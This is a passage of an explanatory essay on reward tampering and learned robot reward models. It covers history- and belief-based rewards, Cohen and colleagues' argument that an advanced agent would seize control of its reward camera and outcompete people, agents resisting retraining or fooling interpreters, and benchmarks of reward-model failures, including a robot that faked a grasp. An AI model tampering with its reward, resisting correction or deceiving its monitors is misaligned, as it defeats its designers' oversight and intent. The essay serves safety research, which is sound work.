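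The intended plan is to push the diamond into the goal area, for a reward of 1. The agent gets more reward by stepping on the first square until fake diamonds fill its view, and then walking to the goal area. If all four squares in view belong to the goal area, it gets a reward of 4, although the grid contains only one diamond, which hasn't moved.

In this example, the agent and the reward function share one camera, so an agent that covers it can no longer see where it is going. That may be enough to deter tampering if the agent needs to see to earn more reward. If the reward function instead uses a separate camera, such as one fixed to a wall, a robot can cover that camera and still see through its own.

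### Rewards based on histories

One remedy is to compute the reward from everything the agent has observed and done, rather than from the latest image alone. Two identical images can then receive different rewards. If the history includes a visit to the square that adds fake diamonds, the reward function can discount the diamonds that appear afterward. Similarly, a reward for having a cup in a closed drawer could depend on whether the history includes the cup going in.

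Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward can always prevent input tampering if some fixed set of rules for choosing actions reliably does the task. This works because the full history records what the agent has done, so the reward function can give reward only as long as the agent has followed those rules. In the grid, it would reward an agent that steps up, pushes the diamond to the right, and then stops.

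Such a reward is useless in practice, because a designer who already knew the right actions could program them directly. The designer wants a reward function that rewards success however the agent achieves it, and the proof doesn't show how to build one. If the agent can influence its observations in ways the designer didn't anticipate, the reward function may still score the history incorrectly.

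### Rewards based on beliefs

The other remedy is a belief-based reward, computed from the agent's own estimate of the world state. The idea comes from Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which illustrates it with his dogs. He cannot see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and fairly happy. He judges how they are doing from his mental model of the house rather than from what he currently sees. Because he cares about the dogs, he also has a reason to avoid anything that would make that model wrong.

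An agent of this kind first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then calculates

reward = sum over possible world states of (probability of the state, given the history × value of the state)

Suppose the agent in the diamond grid is 90% sure that a push will get the diamond into the goal area. Pushing it has an expected reward of 0.9. Covering its own view with fake diamonds has an expected reward of 0, because the agent's model predicts that the image will change but the real diamond will stay where it is. This works only if the model takes the agent's actions into account, since an agent that forgot it had made the fakes could later mistake them for real diamonds.

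Hibbard proved that a small agent of this kind would not deceive itself. Its environment has three on-off variables, and the agent normally observes two of them. It earns a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the third, so it has to infer the third from the other two. It can also flip a switch that replaces its observations with any values it likes. The variables follow a fixed rule 99% of the time, so old observations become less reliable over time. An agent that is 95% sure of the third variable earns 0.95 on average, while one that can only guess earns 0.5. The agent leaves the switch alone because flipping it would make its guesses worse.

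This result covers only one example, and Hibbard acknowledges that it doesn't prove that every agent in some broad class will avoid deceiving itself. The reason for keeping the sensors clear also depends on the environment. If the environment were perfectly predictable, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, so it would have no particular reason to keep its camera working, though it still wouldn't gain from fooling itself.

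### What belief-based rewards depend on

Everitt and colleagues find that a belief-based reward prevents input tampering only if the agent's beliefs track progress on the task and the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

**The agent's beliefs must track the task.** A belief can't contain more information about the world than the history it summarizes. If nothing the agent observes ever depends on whether the drawer contains the cup, its beliefs can't track the cup. Agents often learn their models by predicting future observations, and this training pushes a model to represent the cup only if the cup might affect one of those observations. The diamond grid meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can always restore it. To predict future views well, a model has to keep track of the real diamond even while fake ones cover it. The designer can encourage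 the agent to gather the evidence it needs by giving a reward only when it is clear that the task is done.

**The reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly.** Suppose a network represents its beliefs with two numbers, the probability that the cup is in the drawer and the probability that it isn't. An agent that is 90% sure the cup is there has the belief (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function uses the first number. After more training, the network might store the two probabilities in the opposite order, so the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9). The reward then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the cup nor the agent's confidence has changed. From then on, the agent gets more reward for leaving the cup out of the drawer.

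An agent that foresees such a change may try to prevent it by resisting further training of its model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no incentive to do this if it plans as though its current model will stay in use. This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the agent's model affects the world only through the agent's actions. But someone still has to update the reward function when the model changes. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly recommends recomputing the reward as the agent's model improves. The update should be built into the agent, rather than being an action the agent chooses because it expects to gain from it.

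The agent might also find beliefs that the reward function misinterprets. Ward, Everitt and colleagues argue that if a system's training feedback depends on how an interpreter reads its internal activity, the system has an incentive to fool the interpreter. A belief-based reward could create the same incentive if the training that raises the reward can also change the network that holds the beliefs. Teaching that network to represent a cup in the drawer might be easier than teaching the robot to put one there. Engineers could reduce this risk by training the belief network only to predict observations.

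**The reward must depend on the right part of the world.** Sensors are part of the world too, so a reward can depend on the world state and still be about a sensor. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which the value of a state is the reward number the agent receives in it. The agent then does best in states where a fault holds the number at 1, even if all its beliefs are accurate, including the belief that the number is false. A robot rewarded for believing "the camera shows an apricot" would have the same problem.

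### Can rewards show an agent what they are for?

So far, the designer has chosen what the reward depends on, but an agent often has to infer what its designer wants from the rewards themselves. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no reward data can establish that the goal the designer intended is the right one.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the camera image as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the distal hypothesis, that its reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis, that its reward is the number in the camera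 image.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by putting a piece of paper between the box and the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the agent has written 1 on the paper. The camera records a 1, so the agent receives a reward of 1, which contradicts the distal hypothesis and fits the proximal one. The designer wanted the agent to care about the box, but every reward reaches the agent through the camera, so no reward could count against the proximal hypothesis. After the test, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would use all the energy it could get to protect the camera, leaving people without enough to survive.

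The argument has six assumptions.

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias toward the distal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other without giving up much reward.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. Taking control of its own rewards is one such achievement.
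6. A sufficiently advanced agent can outcompete the people who would try to stop it.

The third assumption is the most relevant to perception, and it won't hold for every agent. For a program that has only dealt with chess positions, "reward comes from winning" may be a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer that stores the score. A robot that can see the camera in its room has less reason to ignore it. The fourth assumption fails if the agent plans only a short way ahead, because even a brief experiment would then take up much of the time it plans for. Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons and several other possible remedies, such as training agents to imitate people, and have concerns about all of them.

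Designers might instead build an agent that treats the feedback it receives only as evidence about the reward they intended. Everitt and colleagues describe such an agent, which tries to maximize the intended reward without ever observing it. It would have no reason to put paper over the camera, since it would learn nothing about the intended reward from feedback it had produced itself. But to interpret feedback, it needs an assumption about how feedback relates to the intended reward, including feedback that someone has tampered with. The agent can't check this assumption against the intended reward, so the designer has to supply it. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

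### Must a trained agent pursue reward?

The main reply to Cohen and colleagues is that an agent trained with rewards need not end up trying to get them. Turner makes this case in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot to clear up trash by pressing a button each time it drops some in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network to make the computations it just performed more likely in similar situations. Those computations were probably about trash and bins, not the button, so training strengthens the robot's tendency to find trash and put it away. If the robot later learns how the button works, it may have no motivation to press it. It may even avoid pressing it, because doing so would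 gradually train it to press buttons instead of clearing up trash.

Turner argues that training favors anything that correlates with reward as much as it favors wanting reward. This is a reply to the objection that training favors whichever agents get the most reward, and so should favor agents that want it. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

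Turner limits this reply to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without having it plan using a learned model of the world, whereas Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that plans. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued against Turner that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods produce agents that aim at reward. Turner concedes that training on many different tasks might encourage an interest in reward, which those tasks have in common. The 2022 essay also leaves aside agents built on language models. These have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to think about reward.

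If Turner is right, a trained agent can pursue something other than what its reward depends on. A robot trained on camera images might come to care about real apricots, provided that real apricots were the only way to get the right image during training. But if holding up a photograph of an apricot also earns the reward, training strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, even if the robot doesn't want reward. An engineer therefore has good reason to make the reward depend on the world, whichever side is right about what advanced agents will want.

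### Goals that the agent never perceives

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy asks when an agent can learn to pursue a reward that it doesn't perceive. People can care about results they never see. Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a charity that fights malaria in Africa. If the donation saves someone's life, Alice will probably never see it.

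An agent can't always learn which actions earn a reward that depends on the state of the world, even if it can't make any irreversible mistakes. Suppose a good state and a bad state produce the same observations whatever the agent does. Under one hypothesis, the first of two actions leads to the good state, and under another, the second does. Nothing the agent observes can favor either hypothesis, so more experience doesn't help.

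Kosoy's solution is to define states by what the agent could observe in them. Two states are different only if some course of action would lead to different observations, or to the same observations with different frequencies. Kosoy proves that for any suitably well-behaved reward on such states, some experiment estimates the reward correctly on average. The reward for a cup in a closed drawer can be defined on such states, because the robot can open the drawer and look.

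Experiments can disrupt the task, though. Kosoy imagines a machine that has to make paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the tools move chaotically and ruins the work. The machine therefore has to learn from occasional looks which lever movements produce paperclips, and then keep the shutter closed. No reward based on the current view would lead it to do this, because it achieves its goal mostly while it can't see the paperclips.

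Under Kosoy's definition, a fake apricot that passed every test the robot could ever carry out would count as the same state as the real one and receive the same reward. Such a reward depends on much more than any single image, but it still depends on the pattern of all possible observations. This resembles Balthazar's objection to theories of perception, that a constancy might pick out a complicated pattern in the light rather than the surface. Most fakes that worry engineers are much cruder, such as a photograph, which a robot can look behind.

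The definition also excludes some reasonable goals. A bodyguard robot might have to step in front of a bullet to save someone. If the bullet destroys the robot, nothing it observes will depend on whether the person survives, so a reward of this kind can't depend on that either.

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values are often about things in a person's model of the world, such as people and trees, rather than raw sense data. For example, people care about strangers they will never meet, and want those strangers to be happy rather than just seem happy. But some of the things in a person's model may not exist. A person might sincerely want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what an AI system should do about that wish. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model of it, correspond to the things in a person's model.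 Hibbard's method needs a solution to part of this problem. A designer who writes a reward for "John Smith is healthy" assumes that the agent's learned model will contain something that matches John Smith and something that matches his health. Matching a cup is easier than matching health, but someone still has to find the part of the network that represents the cup.

### Where constancy comes in

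In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, a perceptual constancy is a way to estimate part of S from O while Θ varies, such as when the light, distance or angle of view changes. A belief-based reward needs an estimate like this.

Constancy also prevents some simple kinds of tampering. Suppose a robot's reward for washing cups depends on how white they look. The robot could increase its reward by turning on a brighter lamp. If the reward instead depends on an estimate of the cups' reflectance that corrects for the lighting, the robot gains nothing by changing the light.

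But networks learn constancies from ordinary variation in Θ, while tampering, by definition, pushes Θ outside the range the designer intended. A network can recognize an apricot in sun and shade, from near and far, and still mistake a good photograph of an apricot for a real one. Its constancies may even make this mistake more likely, since they make the pictured apricot look the same as the light on the photograph changes.

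The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that a reward signal is evidence about what is valuable, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. The agent uses the signal to update its estimate of what is valuable, not of the signal itself. A rational agent of this kind wouldn't manufacture its own rewards, because it would know that they were misleading. De Font-Reaulx compares such rewards to an optical illusion that people can discount once they know its cause. Learning still fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is the signal but healthy eating is what matters.

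People discount an illusion partly by using information that isn't in the image, and an agent can do the same. A robot that has just taped a photograph to a lens has a record of doing so, and can infer from it that the plate is still empty. Most of the networks in the constancy experiments receive only images, with no record of what anyone did to produce them. A reward model that also receives only images could have excellent constancy and still be unable to detect that the robot put the photograph there.

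## How do learned reward models cope with changes of view, lighting and scene?

Researchers now train many robots with scores that a neural network gives to videos of the robots' attempts. The best of these networks can improve a real robot's behavior. But moving the camera can change their scores, and they often reward a robot for putting the right object in the wrong place.

### From a video to a reward

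Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to open a drawer. The older approach is to write a formula for that one task, such as the distance the drawer has moved, which requires some way of measuring the drawer's position. A reward model replaces the formula with a trained network:

reward = F(instruction, video)

The robot attempts the task many times, and the reward model scores each attempt. A training program then adjusts the robot's policy, the network that chooses its movements, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. For a new task, the engineer only has to write a new instruction.

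*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods of this kind. Some detect whether the task is done, while others estimate progress, rank two attempts, or predict how much time is left. Many are vision-language models, either used as they are or trained further on robot videos.

### What a wrong score costs

A false positive is a reward for a failed attempt, and a false negative is a missing reward for a successful one. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50 of its first 1,000 attempts. A reward model whose only error is missing 10% of the successes gives 45 rewards, all for successes. One whose only error is rewarding 10% of the failures gives 145 rewards, 95 of them for failures, so most of its rewards reinforce failed attempts.

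Experiments also show that false positive rewards do more damage than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) describes a test in which researchers randomly flipped a simulated agent's rewards. Turning negative rewards into positive ones slowed learning much more than the reverse. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), agents that received false positive rewards for following instructions did worse than agents that received no rewards for following instructions.

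Random errors also do less harm to a robot's training than a real reward model's errors, because they follow no pattern the robot can learn to exploit. If a real model reliably gives full reward for a hand hovering over a drawer, the robot can learn to hover there instead of completing the task.

Engineers can trade false positives for false negatives by changing how confident a reward model must be before it reports success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model reported success too readily when it simply answered yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives.

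### Two earlier experiments

Researchers have long tried to build rewards that don't depend on the camera's position. In *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2018), Pierre Sermanet, Corey Lynch and colleagues at Google filmed actions with two cameras at once and trained a network to turn each image into a list of numbers. Training pushed the network toward

distance(same moment, other camera) + margin < distance(other moment, same camera)

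The network had to assign similar numbers to two pictures of the same moment, even if they looked quite different, and different numbers to pictures taken by the same camera at different moments. This trains both halves of a constancy, ignoring changes in appearance and detecting changes in the scene. The researchers then rewarded a robot for making its own images match those of a demonstration, and it learned to pour after seeing a person do it.

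But the method treats any passage of time as a change in the scene. If a person holds a cup still for several seconds, training may teach the network to represent those images differently, so it can learn to track both time and the task. Newer reward models have a similar problem.

The other experiment shows that good vision in the judge may not be enough. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents by having people compare short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. Their perceptual constancies were presumably normal, but one flat view did not show how far the hand was from the object. The researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. (In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, this is close to input tampering, because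 the hand's position changed what the camera showed about the object.)

### How accurate are current reward models?

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot videos, with 14 types of robot and many camera positions. Each model scored the end of an attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect), and a person had checked the correct score for every video.

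Two of the 22 models were the researchers' own, trained on about 45,000 examples. Collections of robot videos contain few failures, so the researchers created more. They took a video of a success and either changed the instruction to one the robot hadn't fulfilled or cut off the end of the video. Without these failures in training, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

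The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error, at 0.67 points. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robot data, by 0.91. These figures are averages, and error varied widely between settings. For example, GPT-5's error was 0.28 on videos from one laboratory and 1.37 on videos from another.

Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials.

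| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The gap between the two models is large, although with only 20 trials a difference of one or two successes would mean little. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models led to better robot performance, with a correlation of 0.83.

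Some of Gemini's mistakes were easy for a person to see. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When the researchers prompted it to describe the first video, it incorrectly described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling.

Liang and colleagues built a harder test for newer models, RRM-Bench-1K. It has 1,117 videos of five types of robot carrying out 52 real tasks, with up to three cameras on each attempt. The researchers recorded when each part of a task was achieved or undone, then checked whether each model's score moved in the right direction whenever the true state changed.

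About 90% of the changes were improvements, so a model could look accurate by always predicting progress. The researchers therefore used Macro-F1, which averages a model's scores for detecting improvements and for detecting setbacks. A model that always predicts progress gets 0.47. With a single camera, GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 0.63, and half of the 18 specialized models tested scored below 0.47.

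### Three kinds of failure

A bad score can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

- **Constancy failure.** The score changes although only the appearance of the scene has changed. Better training or information about the camera may help.
- **Hidden outcome.** The score is wrong because the camera did not show whether the task succeeded. The model needs another view, or a memory of what happened earlier.
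- **Misread task.** The outcome is visible, but the model scores it against the wrong goal. More stable vision would not help.

Some mistakes fit none of these categories. A model may understand the task and have a clear view but still miss a small difference. Such a model fails the other requirement of constancy, which is that its response should change when the world does.

### When only the appearance changes

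The most direct test of constancy is to score the same attempt from two cameras. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test in simulation. Rewards from ReWiND, an earlier model, changed by 18.5% overall, and those from the paper's own model, DiTaR, by 3.2%. In one example with a zoomed camera, the average reward changed by 42% for ReWiND and 1% for DiTaR. For two other models, VIPER and Diffusion Reward, it fell by 314% and rose by 34%, respectively.

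A small change in score under a new view, lighting or scene is not enough to show constancy, because the score may also barely respond to real changes. RoboReward's smaller model comes close to this on RRM-Bench-1K, where its score stayed the same through 73% of the real changes, partly because it can give only five grades.

Liang and colleagues found a purer constancy failure in seven models that take input from several cameras and treat one as the main camera. Switching the main camera changed every model's answers more often than rerunning the model on identical input did. Agreement about the direction of change was 10 to 49 percentage points lower. Most of the models still received largely the same pictures, so missing evidence can't explain much of this.

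Information about the camera can reduce the problem, as it did for the networks that estimate distance. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward model the geometry of its camera. When they changed the field of view, its error was about 21% lower than that of a model trained on the same task from pictures alone.

Another approach is to remove most of the appearance before computing the reward. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, did this with a method called FLORA, which learns a reward from five demonstrations. (It is unrelated to Flora-Rewarder, a reward model in RRM-Bench-1K.)

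1. FLORA finds the gripper, the object and the target in the first image.
2. It tracks points on them in three dimensions and describes their positions relative to the objects rather than the camera.
3. A short program turns these positions into an estimate of progress. A language model writes the program, and a search procedure adjusts its numbers to fit the demonstrations.

In simulation, Xu and colleagues tested how well the reward model FLORA ranked successful, partly successful and random attempts. Its correlation with the true ranking was 0.80 in the original scenes. It fell to 0.67 when they turned the camera by 30 degrees, 0.57 when they moved the objects and gripper by 40 centimeters, and 0.53 when they changed the objects' color and size. The next-best model, ReWiND, fell from 0.53 to between 0.40 and 0.45. FLORA was more accurate in every condition, but its accuracy was no more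 stable than ReWiND's.

The researchers also reused a FLORA reward to train a real robot to open a box in changed scenes. The table shows successes out of 20 after 30 minutes of training.

| Change | FLORA | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in two directions | 20 | 10 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in two directions | 19 | 0 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 15 | 2 |
| First new box | 18 | 0 |
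| Second new box | 17 | 0 |

This comparison probably exaggerates ReWiND's constancy failures. Even in the original scene, the robot trained with ReWiND succeeded only 8 times out of 20 after 20 minutes, and needed up to 40 minutes to succeed every time. Some of the zeros may therefore be due to slow learning.

FLORA also limits what a robot can gain from its progress score. In simplified form,

reward = success reward + γ × new progress − old progress

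where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Ignoring γ, a robot that moves from 0.2 to 0.5 gains 0.3, and loses it again if it moves back. It can't collect reward by moving back and forth. Xu and colleagues prove that adding progress in this way doesn't change which behavior is best, and they say that this eliminates reward hacking. But the proof takes the success reward for granted. If a robot can fool whatever detects success, fooling it can still be the best behavior.

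The tests of FLORA changed the color and texture of objects, but not the lighting on its own. RRM-Bench-1K didn't isolate lighting either. So we can't tell from these results whether a reward for clean white cups would still work under a different lamp.

Moving to a new laboratory changes the robot, camera, lighting and background together. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model to judge whether robots had succeeded. The training raised the model's accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, from 88% to 95% on new recordings of a familiar type of robot. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, accuracy was 78% with the training and 79% without it. The trained model's stated probabilities were also less reliable there than in familiar settings.

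Reward models also need to detect small differences that affect the task. A gripper 1 millimeter out of line, for example, can cause an attempt to fail. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of images and asked which was closer to completing the task. Gemini 3 chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller model trained on a robot's own successes and failures reached 94%. Training only on successes lowered accuracy by 26% when one image came from a success and the other from a failure.

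### When the outcome is out of view

Liang and colleagues tested how much a hidden outcome matters by comparing models' performance on 347 videos with a poor view of the task and on videos of the same attempts from a camera that showed enough to judge them. The correct answers were the same for both views, but macro-F1 was lower on the poor views for 24 of 26 models.

| Model | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
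|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Robometer | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Some of these losses may be constancy failures, since nearly all the reduced views still showed part of the evidence and also looked different in other ways. But one example clearly shows the effect of a hidden outcome. A robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the finished task 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the robot's wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer and never showed the bottle opener going in.

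A low score here is a false negative, which is less harmful than a false positive. Liang and colleagues also tested 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task. When seven general vision-language models compared two moments at a time, six falsely reported progress in 55% to 99% of the comparisons.

The researchers conclude that no model they tested could report that it lacked evidence. This result is partly due to their instructions, which in the comparisons required the general models to choose between progress and setback even if the pictures were unclear. When the same models scored a whole video at once, they could leave the score unchanged, and they mostly did.

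More cameras can help. When GPT-6.1 Sol received three views at once, its Macro-F1 for comparisons rose from 0.64 to 0.73. It also beat a majority vote over the three separate views, so the model was combining evidence from them. Tu and colleagues similarly found that scoring several views together reduced errors by 41% to 69% compared with averaging separate scores.

Extra cameras can't show the inside of a closed drawer, so there the reward model still needs a record of what went in.

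### When the model misreads the task

A reward model can give a high score to the wrong action even when its input shows everything that happened. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot was told to put an onion into a big pot, but it left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but the two RoboReward models gave 4 and 5.

Models also had difficulty detecting wrong destinations in RRM-Bench-1K. A robot that places an object neatly in the wrong basket looks successful, unlike one that drops it. The general vision-language models detected 4% to 35% of the 54 wrong-destination setbacks when comparing two moments, and at most 6% when scoring whole videos. These rates were barely higher than the rates at which the same models reported setbacks at any time. No specialized model detected more than half of the 54.

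Models also rewarded motion that achieved nothing. In one video, a robot made the movements of watering a plant but didn't water it, and six of nine models kept or raised their scores. In another, a robot failed three times before it got two flowers to stay in a vase. VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1 raised their scores through every failure, while two versions of Robo-Dopamine lowered theirs each time and ended close to the correct score.

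Many of these models seem to have learned that later frames usually show more progress. Most of their training videos show successes, in which progress increases with time. On 131 attempts that went backward at some point or ended unfinished, the scores of 17 of the 27 models usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. A common test of reward models makes this hard to notice because it measures how steadily scores rise during successful attempts, so scores based only on elapsed time would get a perfect result.

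The wording of the instruction can also change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, scored 2,390 robot videos with an average of nine rewordings of each instruction. They used three models, two of which they also tested, to remove rewordings that changed the meaning. In one case, two instructions both told the robot to pick up a radish and put it in a pink bowl, and differed only in how they expressed the order of the two steps. A model gave the same video 1 out of 5 for one wording and 5 for the other.

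The researchers counted a contradiction whenever a video scored 1 or 2 (failure) with one wording and 4 or 5 (success) with another. Contradictions were usually most common when the rewording described the desired result instead of the action, or the action instead of the result. With these rewordings, contradictions occurred on 61% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% for GPT-5.1 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

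These figures are high partly because each video had several chances to produce a contradiction. A single rewording of the original instruction reversed the judgment 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 10% for GPT-5.1 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The RoboReward models gave contradictory judgments on only 9% and 11% of videos, but the test videos came from the benchmark built alongside these models, which may have given them an advantage. The general models in this study are also older than those in RRM-Bench-1K.

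A reward model's score should change when the goal changes, but not when only the wording does. Liang and colleagues tested sensitivity to the goal by finding moments when a robot had completed part of a task, then having models score that part and the whole task separately. The general models scored the completed part higher than the whole task in 68% to 90% of cases, but the Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29% to 38%. The Robo-Dopamine models had handled the flowers well, but they were less sensitive to the goal in the instruction.

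### How common is each kind?

Cases where the video doesn't show the outcome clearly are the easiest to count. In RRM-Bench-1K, 36% of the videos didn't show enough to judge the task fully, although fewer than 3% showed too little to judge it at all. When Chen had a person label 200 videos from public collections, 65 had outcomes too ambiguous to label. Engineers can therefore expect this problem whenever they use one camera.

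Robots less often make the mistakes that expose a misread task. Wrong destinations accounted for only 3% of the setbacks in RRM-Bench-1K, even though the researchers had looked for such cases. But models miss most of these mistakes. In 34 failed attempts, the robot broke a requirement or moved without the needed effect. Models gave between 3% (Flora-Rewarder) and 72% (VLAC-8B) of these attempts a score typical of a completed task, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 6%.

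There is no comparable figure for constancy failures. The camera experiments measured how much scores changed, or how often models changed their answers about progress, but not how often a new view changed a model's judgment from failure to success.

How much these errors matter depends on how engineers use the scores. A rare mistake does little harm if the score only helps someone choose among existing recordings, and several models are already good at sorting these. When Liang and colleagues used final scores to pick the most complete attempt at each task, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice.

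Training a robot on the scores demands more of the reward model, because training can make a rare mistake common. *CriticHack* (2026) tests this by training simulated robots with a fixed reward model, then checking the simulator to see what they did. In one task, the robot should open the middle drawer, but a partly open drawer above it makes a mistake easy. In another, it should stack a bright red cube, and the wrong cube is either blue or a slightly different red. Liang and colleagues report that this training can increase successes and wrong-object failures at the same time.

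## Is human-like constancy a good test of what a learned reward refers to?

Constancy tests are better for rejecting reward models than for approving them. They can show, for example, that a reward computed from camera images depends partly on the lighting. But a reward that passes every constancy test may still go up when the robot tapes a picture over the lens, because the tests use ordinary changes in a scene and a robot in training isn't limited to those.

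### Why a reward needs constancy

If a reward depends on how bright a cup looks, a robot can earn it by using a brighter lamp instead of washing the cup. A reward computed from images therefore needs constancy wherever the light, distance or camera angle can vary.

A reward can sometimes work without human-like constancy. A scale under a drying rack can measure a cup's weight in any light. In a factory with fixed lamps and a bolted camera, a reward without color constancy may work well for years, as long as the robot can't change the lighting.

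Constancy is also easy to measure. An experimenter needs only images of the same scenes under different conditions and the reward model's scores for them. Engineers who want to test directly whether a robot will learn to tamper have to train it in a setting where it can tamper. If a reward model fails the constancy test, they can discard it before training any robot.

Some evidence suggests that training a network to recover distal properties makes it more human-like, even on difficult images. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six versions of one network, trained on different tasks and images, using faces chosen to make the versions disagree about how different two faces look. The version trained to recover the settings that produced a computer-generated face predicted people's judgments better than the other five, and did so again on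 a second set of faces. However, the test faces came from the same kind of face generator that this version had learned to reverse, which may have given it an advantage.

### The human case

In people, rewards that rest on simple sensory cues may still produce goals about the world. Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes face much the same problem as the designer of a belief-based reward. Genes can specify a circuit that connects to cells in the eye, because those cells are in predictable positions. Such a circuit could reward a baby for looking at anything laid out like a cute face. But people learn concepts such as family and death, and the brain probably doesn't store them in a predictable place. Turner infers that genes can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about their family.

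Turner supports this with the case of people blind from birth, whose brain areas develop quite different functions. A circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place would probably miss it in their brains, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

People nevertheless come to care about their families and dogs, and most don't want to stimulate their own reward circuits instead. Something must connect the crude cues to these values, and perceptual constancy could be part of that connection. A child who sees a dog as the same dog whether it is near or far, in sun or shade, has one stable thing to become attached to.

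Commenters on Turner's essay raised several objections to the claim about genes.

- **Signals from the body.** Genes built circuits for regulating the body long before the cortex evolved. The cortex learns to predict signals such as hunger and fear, so its concepts may be tied to those older circuits from the start. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.
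- **Temporary stand-ins.** A newly hatched chick follows large, persistent, nearby moving things, which are nearly always its parents. Meanwhile its brain learns to recognize them, and this learned recognition gradually replaces the crude rule. Turner replied that the chick's rule uses things it can sense directly, so genes never have to locate a learned concept.
- **Concepts picked out by examples.** Genes could in effect store a few examples of a tree and attach a reward to whichever learned concept responds to them most strongly. Turner thought this possible in theory but unlikely to work. At different times, Turner put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at 3% to 8%.

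Whoever is right about genes, the chick's rule can fail, because a chick that meets a person or a glider at the wrong time may follow that instead. The commenter who described imprinting sees a similar failure in people's sexual attraction to pictures, even though those people have normal perceptual constancy.

The human case is also more about the learner than about the reward. A circuit that rewards the sight of a cute face would presumably respond to a photograph of one. The constancy belongs to the rest of the brain, and the person's values, not the circuit, end up being about dogs. If the analogy holds for robots, it supports Turner's separate claim that an agent can come to pursue something other than its reward, but it is much weaker evidence that a reward model with constancy refers to the world. People also touch things, remember what they have done and learn from other people, and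 any of these could matter more than constancy.

### An invented example

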